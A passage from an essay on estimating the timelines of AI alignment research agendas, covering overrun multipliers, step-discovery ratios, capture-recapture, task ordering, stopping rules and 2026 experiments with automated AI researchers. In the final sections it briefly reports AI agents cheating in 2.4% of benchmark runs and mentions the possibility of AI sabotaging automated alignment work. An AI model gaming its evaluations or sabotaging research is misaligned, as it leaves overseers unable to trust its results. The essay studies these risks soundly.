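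Suppose ten finished projects took 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 2, 2.4, 3 and 5 times as long as planned, and a new team estimates 20 months. The median is 1.6, so the team should allow 32 months for an even chance of finishing on time. Eight of the ten finished within 2.4 times their estimate, so an 80% chance requires 48 months. The team doesn't need to know why any project ran late, because the overruns already include time spent on steps that nobody listed.

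Planners have little data from alignment itself because hardly any of its research agendas have been finished. None of the groups in the seven cases has reached its original goal. Planners could draw on plenty of data from software or drug development, but they would have to guess how closely those fields resemble alignment research.

An estimate based only on finished agendas would be too low, because short agendas finish first. Suppose ten agendas start together and will take 2, 4, 6 and so on, up to 20 years. After eight years, four will have finished, taking an average of 5 years, but the average for all ten will be 11. A careful planner would also include the other six, counting each as lasting at least eight years, as medical statisticians do with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

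In the seven cases, the median time from stating an obstacle to a first partial answer was between 8 and 19 months. A planner can use this range as a rough estimate of the time one unexpected step will add, but also needs to know how many such steps to expect.

### Count new steps as they appear

The discovery ratio, *r*, is the average number of new required steps that researchers find for each step they complete. If a plan has *n* known steps, completing them reveals about *nr* more, completing those reveals *nr*², and so on:

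expected total = *n* + *nr* + *nr*² + … = *n* / (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to a plan with six known steps. The standard deviation is for the case where each completed step reveals either two new steps or none.

| *r* | Expected total steps | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 77 |

When *r* is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, although the work may still end. Suppose each step has a 60% chance of revealing two more, so that *r* is 1.2. The work from one step ends if the step reveals nothing or if the work from both new steps ends. The chance of this, *q*, is given by *q* = 0.4 + 0.6*q*², so *q* = 2/3. The project ends only if the work from all six original steps ends, and the chance of that is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%.

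Using a fixed multiplier means guessing *r*. If all steps take equally long, using Wentworth's factor of 1.5 to 2 means assuming that *r* is between a third and a half.

A team can estimate *r* from its own records, but not precisely. Suppose it has completed ten steps and found six new ones, which suggests an *r* of 0.6. If discoveries come at random, the standard error is about 0.24, so values from 0.36 to 0.84 are plausible. With six steps left on the list, the expected remaining total could be anywhere from 9 to 38.

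Both *n* and *r* also depend on how the team divides the work. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth recounts a conversation about splitting a large problem among small groups. One person objected that nobody knows beforehand how to split it and that the first attempt will fail. Wentworth concludes that the problem itself determines which divisions work, and that researchers have to discover them. If he is right, early counts of completed and discovered steps may be based on a list that the team later discards.

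The value of *r* can also change. It may fall as new obstacles get harder to find, which perhaps happened with ARC's counterexamples. Some steps also become unnecessary, as the estimator did in debate, and a team that counts its steps should subtract them.

### Compare independent lists

Planners can also estimate how many obstacles they have missed by having two teams list obstacles separately and checking how much the lists overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from the share of marked animals in a second catch. Software engineers use it to estimate how many faults inspectors have missed in a design or a program.

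In an invented example, one team names 12 obstacles, another names 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The team with 10 found half of the other team's 12. If it was equally likely to notice any obstacle, it probably found about half of all of them:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have named 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, which leaves about 4 that neither has seen.

The estimate depends heavily on whether two descriptions are judged to refer to the same obstacle. Counting one more pair as a match lowers it to 17 obstacles in total, with 2 unseen, while counting one fewer raises it to 24, with 7 unseen.

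More seriously, researchers who have read the same papers tend to miss the same things. Suppose there are 20 obstacles that any researcher might notice and another 20 that nobody yet has the concepts to describe. If each team lists a random half of the noticeable ones, the lists will share about five, and the method will again give an estimate of 20, half the true number. ARC's contest had this weakness because all the entrants had started from the same report. The estimate can also be too high if one team lists only engineering problems and the other only conceptual ones, because the lists will have little overlap.

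Wentworth offered looser evidence of this kind in 2022, when he pointed out that he, Christiano and the theorist Scott Garrabrant had all come to work on roughly the same problem, how an AI's concepts relate to human ones. That is some reason to think the problem matters, but Wentworth and Garrabrant had discussed the subject in person, so their agreement was not independent.

Wentworth's own remedy for an incomplete list is to work on obstacles that block many different plans, because he reasons that they are also more likely to block a plan nobody has thought of. If one obstacle appears in four of a researcher's five plans and another appears in only one, work on the first is more likely to help with a sixth plan. This approach seems to have worked for Wentworth, who changed his alignment target in 2022 without having to change his daily research. But one person's five plans can miss the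 same obstacle as easily as two teams' lists can. An obstacle that blocks every plan may also be unusually hard, so this method doesn't shorten the estimate.

### Do the most informative work first

Planners can also lose less time to bad surprises by changing the order of tasks. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, advises researchers to start with the tasks that teach them the most per unit of time. Researchers who start with the easy parts, as people are tempted to do, often waste that work when the hard part fails and they have to rethink the whole project.

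For example, a project might need two steps and end if either fails. Step A takes 1 month and fails 10% of the time. Step B takes 3 months and fails 50% of the time.

A first: 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 expected months

B first: 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 expected months

B should come first, although it takes longer. In general, the team should start with the step that has the higher chance of failure per month, which here is 0.17 for B and 0.1 for A.

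This calculation assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also considers failures that can appear at any moment, which sometimes changes the best order. In his example, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes 4 hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If failures appear only at the end, doing the easy task first saves an average of 24 minutes, and doing the hard one first saves 18. If failures can appear at any moment, doing the hard task first is slightly better.

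Quick tests usually save more time than putting the steps in a better order. Suppose the team can spend a week, or 0.25 months, on a test that catches 80% of B's failures and never raises a false alarm. The test ends the project 40% of the time. Otherwise, B's chance of failure falls to one in six, and A should come first. The project's expected length is 0.25 + 0.6 × 3.7, or about 2.5 months. Steinhardt's example is downloading a few thousand items of a dataset and inspecting them before preparing the rest. Toy networks served a similar purpose in research on superposition.

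Miranda (2026) teaches Stanford students a related rule, which is to find the biggest uncertainty in a project and reduce it first. The two rules can conflict when the biggest uncertainty takes a long time to resolve. Suppose one step takes 12 months and fails 60% of the time, and another takes 1 month and fails 30% of the time. The expected time is 12.4 months if the long step goes first and 9.4 months if the short step goes first.

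Steinhardt says that after adopting his approach he went from little progress in over a year to a project every four months, though he had made other changes too. He admits that his probabilities are made up and that nobody can estimate them so well in practice. The method only orders steps that are already on the list. Some of those steps also have to wait for others; for example, researchers needed features before they could trace circuits. But a team that tests the uncertain parts early will probably also find missing steps early, when it has less finished work to discard.

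### Set review points in advance

When an approach produces no results, a team has to decide whether to continue. The approach could be bad, or the problem could be hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who can either keep working on existing approaches or spend resources to think of a new one. Each approach is valid or flawed, and a valid one leads to a solution sooner if the problem is easy. A researcher who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach the same effort and never return to it. If the difficulty is unknown, returning to an earlier approach can be worthwhile.

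Suppose half of all approaches are valid, and the problem is as likely to be hard as easy. A month's work on a valid approach succeeds 80% of the time if the problem is easy and 10% of the time if it is hard. A researcher spends a month on approach A, then a month on approach B, and neither succeeds.

| | After A fails | After B also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 61% | 71% |
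| Chance that A is valid | 35% | 39% |
| Chance that another month on A succeeds | 8% | 7% |
| Chance that a month on a new approach succeeds | 19% | 15% |

B's failure makes A more likely to be valid, because it suggests the problem is hard and A may just need more time. A new approach is still more likely to succeed next month, but by about 8 percentage points instead of 10. If thinking of a new approach takes enough effort, the researcher should go back to the old ones. In Wu's optimal policy, the researcher puts more effort into every existing approach before each new attempt.

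In Wu's model, a researcher never stops thinking of new approaches if a "hard" problem is still solvable, but tries only a limited number if "hard" means impossible. The only downside of working on an existing approach in the model is delay, so a team that pays salaries would have to stop earlier.

Wu's basic model also assumes that each approach is valid or flawed independently of the others. But nearly all of ARC's strategies failed because of the same bad reporter, the human simulator. Steinhardt likewise describes spending months on different approaches before he noticed that they were all failing for the same reason. In such cases, looking for the common cause is better than trying one more variation.

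With a stopping rule, a team decides in advance what result would make it change course. Suppose a team holds a review after every four completed steps and stops if it has found at least four new steps since the last review. If discoveries come at random and *r* is really 0.6, the team has a 22% chance of stopping at its first review. If it stops only after getting that result at two reviews in a row, the chance of stopping by the second review falls to 5%. However, if *r* is really 1.2, a team that waits for two such reviews will continue past the second one half the time. The team also has to agree beforehand on what counts as a new step, because otherwise it can always describe a new step as part of an old one. A team that changes course can choose another goal instead of disbanding, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did in 2025.

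Funders have their own reason to agree on reviews before the work starts. Wu also analyses an entrepreneur who shares the reward for success with an investor, and finds that the entrepreneur tries too few new approaches and spends too long on each. Wu's remedy is to vary the entrepreneur's share over time, which in some cases means tolerating or even rewarding early failure. Research grants seldom work that way, but funders can at least use a review to ask whether it is time to try another approach.

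### When the estimate is too long

Suppose these methods suggest that an agenda needs another 20 years, and its researchers expect advanced AI in 10. They disagree about what follows.

One answer is to drop the agenda. Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that deep theory takes time away from governance and the safety of existing systems. He thinks long-term research is about a tenth as useful if timelines are short. He offers no calculation, but a drop that large is plausible. An agenda that is useful only when complete, and has a 10% chance of being finished in time, is worth a tenth of what it would be with unlimited time.

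Another option is to add people. Soares doubts that the efforts of many researchers simply add up, and unfamiliar problems are hard to split, which supports his view. For example, if an agenda needs 60 person-months of work and 24 of them must be done in sequence, one person finishes in 60 months, three people in 36 (24 + 36/3), and twelve in 27. No number of people can finish in under 24 months. The calculation assumes that newcomers need no training, though training had taken up part of Wentworth's own year.

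Researchers can also aim for partial results. Wentworth said in 2021 that he would change strategy only if AGI seemed to be 18 to 24 months away, because he expected even partial progress in understanding to be worth more than anything else he could do with the time. This works for agendas whose parts are useful separately. An SAE that finds some features can help an auditor, but two thirds of a safety proof may be useless. Partial results can also require unexpected steps. From late 2023, Wentworth and a colleague spent three to four months trying to turn their theory into an image editor. The editor worked poorly, they learned little, and they now consider the attempt a major mistake.

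The last option is to leave the work for AI systems to finish. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can direct the research of future AI systems. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. He therefore thinks researchers may reasonably work on theory that people alone would need decades to make practical. Charbel-Raphaël agrees that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing but questions how much better. A mistaken theory could also lead AI systems to build on its errors, so he suggests leaving them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or verification.

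*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the number of attempts matters more than time, which all of the answers above treat as the main constraint. On this view, people would probably learn to align a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would probably settle on a wrong answer after three hundred years of theory with no chance to test it on one, much as scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun goes round the Earth. A budget in years would therefore be misleading unless the plan includes informative tests. The argument assumes that people can learn little from weaker systems. If results from tests on those systems carry over even partly, extra years are worth having because they allow more tests.

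### What AI labour changes

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 suggest which parts of a research budget AI can already reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known kinds of misbehaviour to correct, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed ways to train a small model, saw how each scored on three to five benchmarks, and built on one another's results. For all ten kinds, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

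Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, compared with up to $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Even so, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

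In this experiment, people had already identified each problem and built the tests for it. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks and left out tasks that are hard to supervise, such as ELK. Even with clear scores, they found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored and excluded those runs.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work without a fixed score. They gave the central research question from each of two unpublished conference papers to an agent, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

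The agents' weaknesses are relevant to unanticipated steps. Both dropped their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, had nearly all the same faults. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

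Together, the experiments suggest that AI reduces the time needed to carry out a well-defined step much more than the time needed to find out which step is missing. For example, the plan with six known steps and an *r* of 0.8 grows to an expected 30 steps. Suppose each step takes a month to carry out, and people first need two months to recognise and define each of the 24 new ones. The plan then takes 30 + 48 = 78 months. If AI carries out the steps ten times faster, the plan still takes 3 + 48 = 51 months. The saving would be much larger if AI could also define the new steps, but neither experiment shows that it can.

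People also need time to check what the AI produces. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if a solution exists and no AI sabotages the work. Much alignment work is hard to judge, so the results could look convincing yet contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Wentworth thinks that people's understanding limits how much alignment research they can hand over. He compares them to a client who asks an expert for something impossible, such as seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink.

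Undetected errors also become more likely as a plan gets longer. If each of the 30 steps has a 2% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one step is wrong is about 45%. If checking takes a person half a month per step, checking all 30 adds 15 months to the 51.
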